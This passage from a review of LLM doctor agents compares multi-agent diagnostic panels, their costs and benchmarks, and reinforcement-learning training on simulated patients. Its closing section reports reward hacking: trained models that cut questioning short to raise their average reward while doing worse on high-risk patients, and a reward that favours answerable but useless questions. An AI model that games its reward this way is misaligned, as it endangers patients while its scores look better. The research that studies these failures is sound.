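The full system scored 10.3 points higher than the starting version, but only 2.5 points higher than the version with just the summariser. The other three agents added those 2.5 points entirely on the exam questions and short vignettes. On both collections of published case reports, the summariser alone matched the full system, scoring 27.4% on one and 66.6% on the other, with a small fraction of the model calls.

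The gains were also smaller on other models. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.8% on Grok-4.1 and from 51.5% to 54.5% on DeepSeek-V3.2. On the PubMed case reports, both models did worse with the full system than with the two-agent version. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 63.8% on Grok-4.1 and from 65.8% to 60.5% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

The scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 don't support Sanghvi and colleagues' claim that every layer of the design helped on every model. With the better prompt and the questions about rival diagnoses from turn 10, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 54.7%, slightly more than with the full system, so the four extra agents added nothing. Sanghvi and colleagues developed the prompts and chose the threshold and turn 10 using GPT-4o, so the design may not suit models with different weaknesses. The newest models differ from GPT-4o more than these two do.

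### Specialists on call

MeDxAgent consults all ten of its doctor agents at every turn from turn 10, whatever the patient's complaint. Aegle, which freezes its record before diagnosing, calls specialists only as needed, starting while it is still taking the history.

The system keeps its record in the SOAP format that doctors use for notes: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. At each turn, an orchestrator agent reads the conversation and the record. If only a simple fact is missing, it proposes the question itself. If the symptoms could involve several organs, it calls the relevant specialist agents, which work in parallel without seeing one another's replies. This should keep one specialist's idea from spreading to the rest. Each specialist proposes questions and changes to the record.

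Another agent, the aggregator, checks the proposals, updates the record and then uses it to write one question for the patient. Once the record is complete, the specialists diagnose from it separately, and the aggregator combines their opinions.

Chen and colleagues compared Aegle with other ways of using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the 1,500 ClinicalBench cases. In MedAgents, an earlier system, specialist agents write and revise a shared report. MDAgents chooses between one agent and a team based on how hard the case looks.

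| Method | Correct diagnoses | Specialists called per round |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 25.6% | none |
| One agent reasoning step by step | 39.6% | none |
| One agent exploring several lines of reasoning | 38.0% | none |
| MDAgents | 25.7% | 3.7 |
| MedAgents | 39.2% | 5.0 |
| Aegle | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Aegle beat a single agent that reasoned step by step, which neither of the earlier teams did. It used far fewer specialists than they did, so its lead probably comes more from how it handles the record than from the number of opinions.

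Chen and colleagues also removed Aegle's parts one at a time. Its notes became much worse without the structured record, and moderately worse without the choice of specialists or when the specialists no longer worked separately. The record was thus the most important part of Aegle, as it was of MeDxAgent. But this experiment measured the quality of the notes, which is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. MDAgents' notes had the second-best score for clinical reasoning, 68.4 against Aegle's 72.8, but its diagnoses were hardly better than those of one agent.

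The design also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues mention longer waits, a growing amount of text for the model to process, and specialists who make overlapping suggestions.

### A team that changes between rounds

In *DynamiCare* (Shang, He and colleagues, 2025), the team of specialists changes during the consultation. A central agent chooses one to five specialists from the patient's basic details and reason for coming. Each specialist proposes a question or a diagnosis and rates its own confidence, and the specialists then vote on one another's proposals. The system takes the first proposal that wins enough support, or the most confident one if none does. After each reply, the central agent may add or dismiss specialists. In the paper's example, a neurologist and a neurosurgeon handle the first two rounds, and the central agent then adds a radiologist to help with CT scans.

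They tested the system on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as STAGE-Med's cases. The doctor agents could list up to ten diagnoses. The table shows how often at least one of the patient's recorded diseases was among the top five, and what share of the recorded diseases appeared in the top ten.

| Doctor | At least one in the top five | Share found in the top ten | Questions asked |
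|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, changing team | 63.4% | 58.8% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1, one agent | 58.0% | 41.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, changing team | 51.4% | 43.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one agent | 47.8% | 31.8% | 0.7 |

The teams did better with both models, but they also asked at least twice as many questions. Some or all of the gain may come from the extra information, which a single agent could have collected if its instructions had made it keep asking. Shang and colleagues didn't test a team with fixed members, so their results can't show whether changing the members matters.

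The scoring is also generous, because naming any recorded disease counts as a success. The sample record describes a man who needed a pacemaker, and his diagnoses include high blood pressure. A doctor agent that listed high blood pressure would succeed without finding out why his heart was beating too slowly.

Shang and colleagues also compared DynamiCare with MediQ's own method on the MediQ multiple-choice cases, using GPT-4.1 for both. DynamiCare scored 92.0% against 67.0% on 200 exam questions, and 96.4% against 72.1% on 140 skin cases. These leads of about 25 points are much larger than the five points the team of agents gained over a single agent on the hospital records. Much of the difference between DynamiCare and MediQ probably comes from other features of the systems, such as their prompts or the way the patient agent answers.

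### One agent against several

A fair test gives the single agent as much computation as the team. *AI Consilium* mainly criticizes medical multi-agent research for failing to do this, since using a team usually changes several things at once and researchers attribute their combined effect to the discussion.

STAGE-Med is one of the few consultation studies that report how much text their agents process. When Li and colleagues let three unrestricted agents take 24 steps each instead of six, average accuracy rose from 35.5% to 38.0%, and the amount of text processed rose more than fourfold. Adding a fourth agent while keeping six steps each gave about the same accuracy and increased the text by a third. MedAgents, which they adapted to ask questions, scored about 30%, slightly below a model that had seen only the main complaint. In one case of pancreatitis, it recruited a liver specialist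 after a scan showed something near the liver, and its later questions pursued that finding.

The most careful comparisons use static diagnosis or exam questions, so they test how teams interpret findings but not how they collect them. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer separately, read a summary of all three analyses and answer again, which took nine model calls per question. They compared this with asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. On US exam questions, asking one model five times scored 3.1 points higher with Qwen3-32B and 4.4 points higher with the small Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods were about equal with Llama-3.3-70B, and also on a set of Vietnamese questions.

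After the discussion, all three agents also agreed more often, but their agreement became a weak sign that they were right. When one agent had the right answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the first agent switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. On the US questions, unanimous answers after the discussion were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had also agreed beforehand, and 58% to 63% of the time if they had started out split two to one. A system that uses agreement to decide when to stop or call a doctor should therefore use the votes from before the agents read one another's views.

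Agents that debate can diagnose less accurately than agents that cooperate. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested GPT-5.1 on 302 complete cases of rare disease. A single agent scored 48.5%, with half marks for near misses. A chain of a resident, a senior resident and an attending physician scored 50.0%, and three specialists with a chairman scored 49.8%. These differences are too small to mean much. A debate in which a critic had to attack every proposed diagnosis scored only 27.3%. The correct disease came up in 44.0% of the debates, but the agent that made the final decision often rejected it after the critic's objections.

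If shared errors are the problem, mixing models from different companies should help. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared teams of three doctor agents, which had no specialist roles and were given complete cases. On one set of 88 rare-disease cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone included the right disease in its ten suggestions 70.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a team of three Gemini agents. On the largest set, 370 cases, a team of Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's o4-mini included the right disease in its ten suggestions 57.2% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the best single-model team. But the mixed team ranked the right disease first in 35.7% of cases, and Gemini alone in 36.2%. Mixing models seems to help more with widening the differential diagnosis than with choosing from it.

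Much of a team's apparent advantage may come from the ability of its supervisor, the agent that makes the final choice. In all of Yuan and colleagues' teams, the supervisor was o4-mini. On 165 difficult case reports, Gemini alone was right 20.0% of the time and three Geminis supervised by o4-mini were right 33.9% of the time, but o4-mini alone was right 32.1% of the time.

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared teams of agents with single agents, looking for false or unsupported claims in the reasoning as well as wrong answers. Teams beat a single agent on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons. On false and unsupported claims, only 12 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the team did worse in eight of them. All four improvements came from GPT-5.4-mini. To test the final agent's role, the researchers kept everything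 the other members of a Qwen3-32B team had written and had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer. On exam-style questions, the share of claims that contradicted medical references fell from 9.3% to 4.3%, close to the 4.2% for GPT-5.4-mini working alone.

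## Ordering tests under a budget

Most of the doctor agents described so far treat a test as one more question. In AgentClinic, a CT scan uses up one of 20 turns, just as a question about a cough does, and the judge in MVME doesn't penalise unnecessary tests. For a patient, a question takes seconds and rarely does harm, but a test costs money, and its result may take hours or days to arrive while the illness gets worse. Some tests are also risky. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and a biopsy can cause bleeding.

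Tests also produce false alarms. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it, which means the other 5% get an abnormal result. If the results are independent, a healthy person who has seven such tests has a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95⁷). When a disease is rare, most positive results can be false. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a scan detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Only nine of the 58 or 59 positive results, about 15%, are correct. Doctors often have to follow up a positive result with further tests, so one unnecessary test can lead to several more.

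A benchmark that counts only correct diagnoses ignores all of this, and a doctor agent can do well on it by ordering everything.

### The price of a consultation

Nori and colleagues calculate the cost of each consultation as well as scoring it. In their simulation, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions, including requests for physical examination findings. The visit ends when the doctor agent orders a test, so a question asked after the results seems to start a new visit, which costs another $300.

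To price a test, a language model translates the plain-language order into standard US medical billing codes, using several codes for a complicated test. The system then looks up the codes in a 2023 price list that a large US health system published under federal price-transparency rules. It found codes for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

These rules favour asking many questions before the first test, because extra questions in the same visit are free but returning to ask more after a test requires another paid visit. The office worker with the blocked womb would have paid for a second visit, because her doctor agent asked about past operations only after seeing her ultrasound.

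Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness, waiting time and insurance limits. A CT scan usually costs less than an MRI scan, for example, but an MRI scan involves no radiation. They also count costs only up to the diagnosis, so a wrong answer adds nothing to the total, however harmful it would be. Gorry's programs put the cost of tests and the penalty for errors on one scale, whereas SDBench reports accuracy and cost separately and doesn't specify how much an extra correct diagnosis is worth.

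### How the panel chooses an action

The panel that solved the hand-sanitizer case is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft designed with physicians to do well on both measures. One language model plays all five roles.

| Role | Job in each round |
|---|---|
| Dr Hypothesis | Keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding |
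| Dr Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases |
| Dr Challenger | Looks for anchoring and contradictory evidence, and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that would reveal as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little |
| Dr Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

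A round begins when new findings arrive. The roles discuss them in a fixed format and agree either to ask up to five questions, to order up to three tests or, if the panel is certain enough, to give a diagnosis. The model estimates the probabilities rather than calculating them, so the panel only approximates choosing tests by information gain.

In the published transcript for the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, for example, the panel asked 15 questions in its first three rounds, all within one $300 visit. In the fourth round, its leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, and it chose a cheap blood test for IgG4. Dr Test-Chooser added routine blood tests that needed no second blood draw. Dr Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but accepted that the blood test was quicker and cheaper. Dr Stewardship approved the order because all the tests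 were cheap and none was a duplicate.

When IgG4 came back normal, the panel moved on to a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the same tissue. Dr Challenger noted that the X-rays would still be useful if the biopsy suggested lymphoma, which rarely causes the same bone changes. Dr Stewardship allowed the biopsy because the panel's rules require proof from tissue. The debate takes up only a few lines of text in both rounds.

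In the hand-sanitizer case, the panel saved money by asking before testing. The question about hand sanitizer was free because the patient was already paying for the visit. The visit accounted for at least $300 of the $795 bill, so the tests cost at most $495 in total. Working alone, o3 had spent $3,431 on the same case and got it wrong. According to Nori and colleagues, Dr Stewardship makes the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less money, especially by asking the patient, and does not simply reject expensive tests.

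They also read various cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression. o3 also tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diagnosis it currently suspected, but not the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar.

Part of the saving may simply come from the instructions. Models working alone are told to ask enough questions and order enough tests, with no mention of cost, while MAI-DxO has a role dedicated to saving money. A fairer comparison would also tell the lone model to limit costs.

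### From an instant answer to an ensemble

Nori and colleagues tested five versions of the panel. The instant-answer version diagnoses from the opening summary alone. The question-only version can question the patient but not order tests, so its bill is always $300. The budgeted version has a budget tracker, a separate model call that adds up the costs so far and estimates the price of each proposed test. The panel can cancel tests before ordering them. The unconstrained version has no tracker and no limit. The ensemble runs several unconstrained panels on the same case, and another panel chooses the final diagnosis from theirs. Its bill includes every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once.

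The table shows results from the 2025 preprint. All the MAI-DxO versions in it run on o3.

| Doctor | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted panel cost 69% less than o3 alone and was about as accurate, diagnosing only four more of the 304 cases correctly. Removing the budget added $2,339 per patient and produced two more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $117,000 per additional correct diagnosis. The ensemble added another $2,449 per patient and 3.6 correct diagnoses per 100, or about $68,000 each. These costs per diagnosis are very uncertain, because two points on 304 cases is only six cases. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile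 also depends on the disease, since finding a curable cancer could easily justify it but naming an illness more precisely without changing the treatment would not.

Several panels contributed tests to the ensemble, but it cost only about one and a half times as much as a single unconstrained panel, so the panels must have ordered many of the same tests.

The panel made every model Nori and colleagues tested more accurate, by an average of 11 points, and weaker models generally gained most. They developed it mainly on GPT-4.1, but it also helped models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. For o3 and o4-mini, the unconstrained version's gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance, but the saving was clear. The ensemble's gain in accuracy with o3 was statistically significant. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel gives weaker models a structure for reasoning that they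 lack, while mostly making stronger models more disciplined. None of the five versions tests the panel with just one role removed, so the scores don't show which roles matter.

### The physicians in the comparison

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They typed questions and test orders to the same Gatekeeper as the models, and averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The best physician reached 41% accuracy. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, because the original cases are online, and from using language models.

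The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the models' results on all 304. On those 56 cases, the unconstrained panel was right 83.9% of the time at an average cost of $5,084, making it about four times as accurate as the physicians but 72% more expensive. The preprint's claim that MAI-DxO costs 20% less than physicians applies to the budgeted version and compares costs on two different sets of cases.

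The physicians also made one request at a time, while the panel could send several together. When Nori and colleagues reran the panel on the 56 cases with only one request per turn, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, probably because the result of one test can make the next unnecessary. They kept the grouped orders in their main results because real doctors group tests to spare patients repeated needle sticks and long waits.

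### The 2026 results

Science published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026. It keeps the 304 journal cases and adds 325 patients from hospital emergency departments. The main model is now GPT-5, and one group of physicians could consult textbooks and the internet. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe their hospital cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves.

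The figures below for the journal cases come from two news reports, Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), on a Russian security news site, and the Chinese report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026).

| Doctor | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22.3% | not given |
| Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
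| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%.

KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that consultations cost less when the panel plans them than when doctors do, but this is true only of the budgeted versions. Without a budget, the panel spent about $700 more per patient than physicians with references. With the tighter budget, it spent 28% as much as those physicians and lost only 3.6 points of accuracy compared with the unconstrained version. By the same arithmetic as before, removing the tighter budget cost about $115,000 per extra correct diagnosis, close to the figure for o3.

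In one published case, the panel reached a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone missed. The patient had suffered falls and weak legs for months, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and attributed the illness to a combination of causes. The panel connected the gums and teeth with the patient's stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It suspected scurvy, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed it. As with the hand sanitizer, facts about the patient's life pointed to a simple, specific test.

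### How much comes from the model

On the journal cases, MAI-DxO beat physicians with references by 47.1 points. GPT-5 alone beat them by 42.8 points, or 91% of that lead, and the virtual panel added the remaining 4.3. Antipov also concludes that the panel can't explain most of the gap.

The panel's share of the lead over physicians varies with the model and the cases. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, gives results for several models. With the panel, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to almost 69%, still about 10 points below GPT-5 alone. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, rose from 72% to almost 87%, so the panel supplied roughly 30% of its lead over the physicians.

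Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5. Ordering too few tests probably wasn't the cause, because GPT-5.5 spent slightly more alone than with the panel. It may have chosen tests less well or held on to early ideas, faults the panel is meant to correct. The result suggests that a panel can remain useful as models improve, since its benefit doesn't shrink steadily with each new model.

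The panel helped less on the emergency cases. GPT-5 did about as well alone as with the panel, at a similar cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way. Microsoft's researchers replied that accuracy gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson added that the panel helps with the wider problem of improving accuracy and cost together. Neither reply quite fits these cases. GPT-5 scored about 80%, and GPT-5.5's higher score shows that GPT-5 had at least five points left to gain. The panel didn't lower the cost much either. Ordinary emergencies may call for standard tests, which would leave the panel few poor choices to correct.

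This makes the panel most useful to a hospital in difficult cases and when it has a budget. For other cases, a good model with simple instructions may be enough.

### Objections and Microsoft's replies

The physicians were generalists, and the journal cases are ones that generalists would normally refer. The 2026 study used general practitioners, hospital doctors and emergency doctors, all working alone, and included no specialists. Nori and colleagues reply that the cases cover too many fields for any one doctor to master. They call the physicians' score a first approximation and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team. This explains their choice of doctors, but it also means that the 36% is weak evidence of the care such patients would get in a good hospital. The cases are records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and the reference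 diagnosis is the one published with each record.

The emergency cases are a fairer test, because emergency doctors and other generalists do see such patients. MAI-DxO's lead of 33.5 points there is therefore more persuasive than its larger lead on the journal cases. Some of the lead may still come from the simulation's text-only format, since a doctor in an emergency department can see how ill a patient looks and examine the patient directly. The simulation also presents scans as written reports, so neither the doctors nor the models had to interpret an image.

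Every patient in the journal cases is ill, so those cases can't be used to measure how often a doctor agent raises false alarms. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the gains carry over to everyday illnesses. The emergency cases give some evidence on everyday illnesses but probably none on false alarms, because patients with discharge summaries were usually ill enough to be admitted to hospital. An agent that orders tests for everyone would look good on both sets but would raise many false alarms in a waiting room where most people have something minor.

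Microsoft defends the Gatekeeper's invented test results by citing the physicians' check for leaks, but that check doesn't cover how the results affect the bills. Invented results are probably more clear-cut than real ones, so doctor agents and physicians in SDBench rarely have to pay for repeat tests after a misleading blood test or a failed biopsy, and their bills are probably too low.

The prices are estimates from one American health system. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that costs vary between countries, hospitals and insurers, and that their figures leave out doctors' reporting time, equipment maintenance and patients' travel. They argue that the comparisons still hold because the same prices apply to everyone. This is a good argument where the differences are large, as between the budgeted panel and o3 alone, but a weaker one for close comparisons, which could reverse in a country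 where scans are cheap and specialists' time is expensive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the savings are calculated within the benchmark and that no hospital has yet observed them. Running the model adds very little to the cost, about 15 cents per case for o3 by Nori and colleagues' estimate.

A system can also lower the bill without choosing better tests. Nori and colleagues write that a practical system would have to consider other factors, such as each test's risk and discomfort, the delay in getting results when someone is acutely ill, and whether the hospital can do the test at all. MAI-DxO has no budget for any of these. A natural next step would be to track hours as well as dollars, and the experiment with single requests suggests that such a system would sometimes choose differently.

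All 15 authors work at Microsoft and own shares in the company. They have released SDBench's code, so other researchers can test their own models and panels. Researchers need a licence from the publisher to use the journal cases, and training and a data agreement to use the hospital cases.

### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL reports that the study will start in the emergency department's waiting room with triage, or deciding how urgently each person needs care. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, from triage to the decision to send them home. Those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, expects the study to be the largest of its kind. EconoTimes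 reports that the company has given no start date.

A waiting room includes people with minor complaints, so the study could provide the false-alarm rate that the journal cases can't. But because the patients' care continues as usual, MAI-DxO presumably won't be able to order its own tests. The study would then show how well MAI-DxO questions patients and judges urgency, but not whether it really saves money on tests. It also couldn't show whether patients do better with MAI-DxO, since their treatment wouldn't depend on its advice.

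## Training the doctor agent on simulated patients

MAI-DxO improves consultations through instructions alone, without changing the language model. Researchers can also train the model itself on simulated patients. This training can adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, for questioning patients.

### From imitation to practice

The simplest training uses recorded consultations. The model reads a conversation up to some point and predicts the doctor's next sentence, and training adjusts the weights to make the real sentence more likely. This teaches the style of a doctor's questions better than their purpose, because a transcript shows the question the doctor chose but not the reason or the alternatives. If a doctor asked a coughing patient about recent travel, the model learns that questions about travel follow coughs, but not what another question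 would have revealed.

In reinforcement learning, the doctor agent learns from its own consultations instead of transcripts. It holds a whole consultation with a patient agent, an evaluator scores the consultation, and training makes the choices in high-scoring consultations more likely. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the doctor agent consults the same simulated patient several times and each score is compared with the average. The consultations differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If three consultations score 12, 9 and 6, the average is 9, so training makes the choices in the first more likely and those in the third less likely. Training ignores the patient's words because the doctor agent didn't choose them.

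This training produces a policy, a learned tendency to choose certain actions in certain situations. DDO trained a small separate network this way, while the systems below train the language model itself. Their main difficulty is that a single score at the end credits every question in a good consultation equally, including the unhelpful ones.

### DoctorAgent-RL

In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. The model first imitated 1,000 consultations, to which another model had added the reasoning behind each question. It then practised on a patient agent, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a hidden patient profile. Each practice consultation had a random limit of two to ten turns, and the system told the doctor agent how many remained.

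The consultation evaluator adds up three rewards:

R = R_accuracy + R_information + R_compliance

The accuracy reward compares the doctor agent's diagnosis and treatment advice with the reference:

R_accuracy = 5 × (F1_diagnosis + F1_recommendation)

Feng and colleagues score diagnoses with F1, as MVME does, but count shared words instead of shared diseases. "Viral pneumonia" scores 0.5 against "bacterial pneumonia", although the treatments differ, and "heart attack" scores 0 against "myocardial infarction". They chose this crude rule because a doctor agent could learn to exploit the weaknesses of a more flexible judge.

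R_information adds 1 for each question the patient agent answers and subtracts 2 for each one it refuses, to discourage repeated or unhelpful questions. R_compliance subtracts 2 for each question that breaks the format rules and 5 if the consultation ends without a diagnosis.

The information reward is large compared with the others. A doctor agent that asks three answerable questions and gets everything right earns 13 points (3 + 10), while one that asks nine and gets half the words right earns 14 (9 + 5). The reward therefore encourages questions that the patient can answer, whether or not the answers help. The turn limit probably reduced this effect, since the agent trained by imitation alone held longer consultations than the finished one.

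The practice cases come from MTMedDialog, which Feng and colleagues built from three collections of Chinese online consultations and translated into English. It has 8,086 training cases and 2,082 test cases in eight disease categories. A larger Qwen model graded the diagnoses and advice. DoctorAgent-RL averaged 53.9 out of 100, higher than every other model tested, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several medical models. BioMistral, one of the medical models, asked the most questions but scored lowest because it kept repeating itself. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, human evaluators also rated DoctorAgent-RL highest for diagnosis, question quality and the information it collected.

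Training by imitation alone, without the practice stage, lowered the average score by 6.5% and produced the longest consultations of any version, because the model recited sequences of questions. Practice without imitation lowered the score by 5.5% and produced the shortest consultations, because the model rarely asked questions on its own initiative. Training with a fixed turn limit lowered the score by only 1.2%, but the agent then kept to that number of turns regardless of the limit it received.

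### Rewarding evidence as well as the answer

The doctor agent in DoctorAgent-RL can only ask questions. *TrustMed-RL* trains a doctor agent for consultations of 20 to 30 decisions, using rare-disease case reports and their images. In the history phase, the agent questions the patient. In the workup phase, it chooses among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consults eight specialist departments and searches medical literature. When the agent orders a scan, it receives only the image and must consult the right department to get the report.

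When images arrive, the agent has to check them, because in some cases the system has swapped the image for one of the wrong type or body part. The agent can abstain and hand the case to a clinician if it finds a mismatch or if the case is beyond its knowledge.

The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, first imitated 1,287 consultations, mostly by larger models. It then practised in about 37,000 consultations, with limits that rose from 4 to 10 questions, 10 to 20 workup actions and 1 to 3 searches. The training compared whole consultations, as GRPO does, and also individual decisions made at similar stages, so that it could credit a good decision separately.

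The reward for a diagnosis depends on the evidence behind it:

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

Here d is the credit for the diagnosis (0, 0.5 or 1), and c is the share of the available image studies whose specialist reports the agent obtained. A fully correct diagnosis scores 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. If d is 0, the score is 0 however many reports the agent obtained, so it can't collect points just by ordering everything.

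| How the consultation ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis after some workup | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis with no workup | −0.05 |
| Diagnosis after accepting a swapped image | −0.10 |
| Reporting a swapped image | 0.90, or 0.65 if the agent misidentifies the fault |
| Reporting a fault that isn't there | −0.10 |
| Abstaining on a case beyond the model's knowledge | 0.15, rising to 0.45 during training |
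| Abstaining for that reason on any other case | −0.05 |

These values give the agent little reason to admit uncertainty. Late in training, about one in five cases without a swapped image is beyond the model's knowledge. If the agent can't tell which cases these are, abstaining earns it 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.05 on average. Once it has all the reports, it therefore does better to guess whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. A clinic would probably want to penalize a wrong diagnosis more than an unnecessary referral.

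The table shows results on 2,500 test cases. A diagnosis counts as correct if it names the right disease, even without details such as the subtype.

| Model | Correct | Correct with at least half the test findings | Test findings obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 6.6% | 30.8% |
| After imitation | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% |
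| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% |

After training on simulated patients, the small model diagnosed about as well as GPT-4o and gathered more evidence than GPT-5. It gathered more partly because the training rewarded it for doing so, and GPT-5 still diagnosed far better with less evidence. When the details of the diagnosis also had to match, the trained model scored 15.3% and GPT-4o scored 20.8%.

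Practice also lowered the share of incorrect images the agent caught, from 92.2% after imitation to 82.2% for images of the wrong type, and from 73.3% to 52.6% for images of the wrong body part. False alarms fell too, from 3.9% to 2.2%, so the agent seems to have become more likely to accept any image. The paper suggests that the training put too little weight on telling the two faults apart. It also notes that the agents didn't all see the same swapped images, which complicates the comparison.

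### Rewards that teach shortcuts

A reward that counts only the final result can teach the agent to stop early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this using artificial tasks simple enough to calculate the best sequence of questions. In one task, a small medical model meets a patient with chest or abdominal pain, can ask about any of 18 findings, and chooses one of five actions. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient, minus 0.03 per question.

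For one test patient with a dangerous abdominal condition, the best policy was to ask four questions and choose emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. After GRPO training on this reward, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17.

The average reward hid failures on high-risk patients. Training raised the average from 0.251 to 0.285, but the reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though the test set had only two of them. The number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further from the best policy's 3.9. Skipping three questions adds 0.09 to the reward for every patient, while losing 0.75 on one emergency in 30 patients lowers the average by only 0.025. A task about repeat prescriptions, with seven high-risk patients, showed the same pattern more strongly. After the model had learned careful questioning by imitation,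 reinforcement learning raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and lowered its reward on high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032.

During training, Murphy and Saenz gave the model a bonus for each question that reduced uncertainty, equal to the fall in entropy times a constant, λ, that they set. In the task with chest and abdominal pain, the average reward rose to 0.313, although the model still asked only 2.1 questions. They varied λ in a third task, about doses of blood thinners. A useful question in that task lowered entropy by about 0.33 (measured with natural logarithms), so the bonus exceeded the 0.03 penalty for asking only when λ was above about 0.09.

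| λ | Payment for a useful question | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.1 |

The best policy asked about 2.8 questions, and a λ of 0.1 came closest to that number. But the average reward was then slightly lower than with no bonus for questions, because questions add little value in that task. Calculating exact bonuses like these also requires a known probability for every finding, so other systems estimate a question's value. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), an evaluator scores the doctor agent at every turn. ProMed, as *ATPO* (2026) describes it, divides the credit among questions with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing a team's gains among its members.

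Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching behaviour that the model never shows. When Murphy and Saenz removed every emergency from the imitation examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so training had no such choices to reward.

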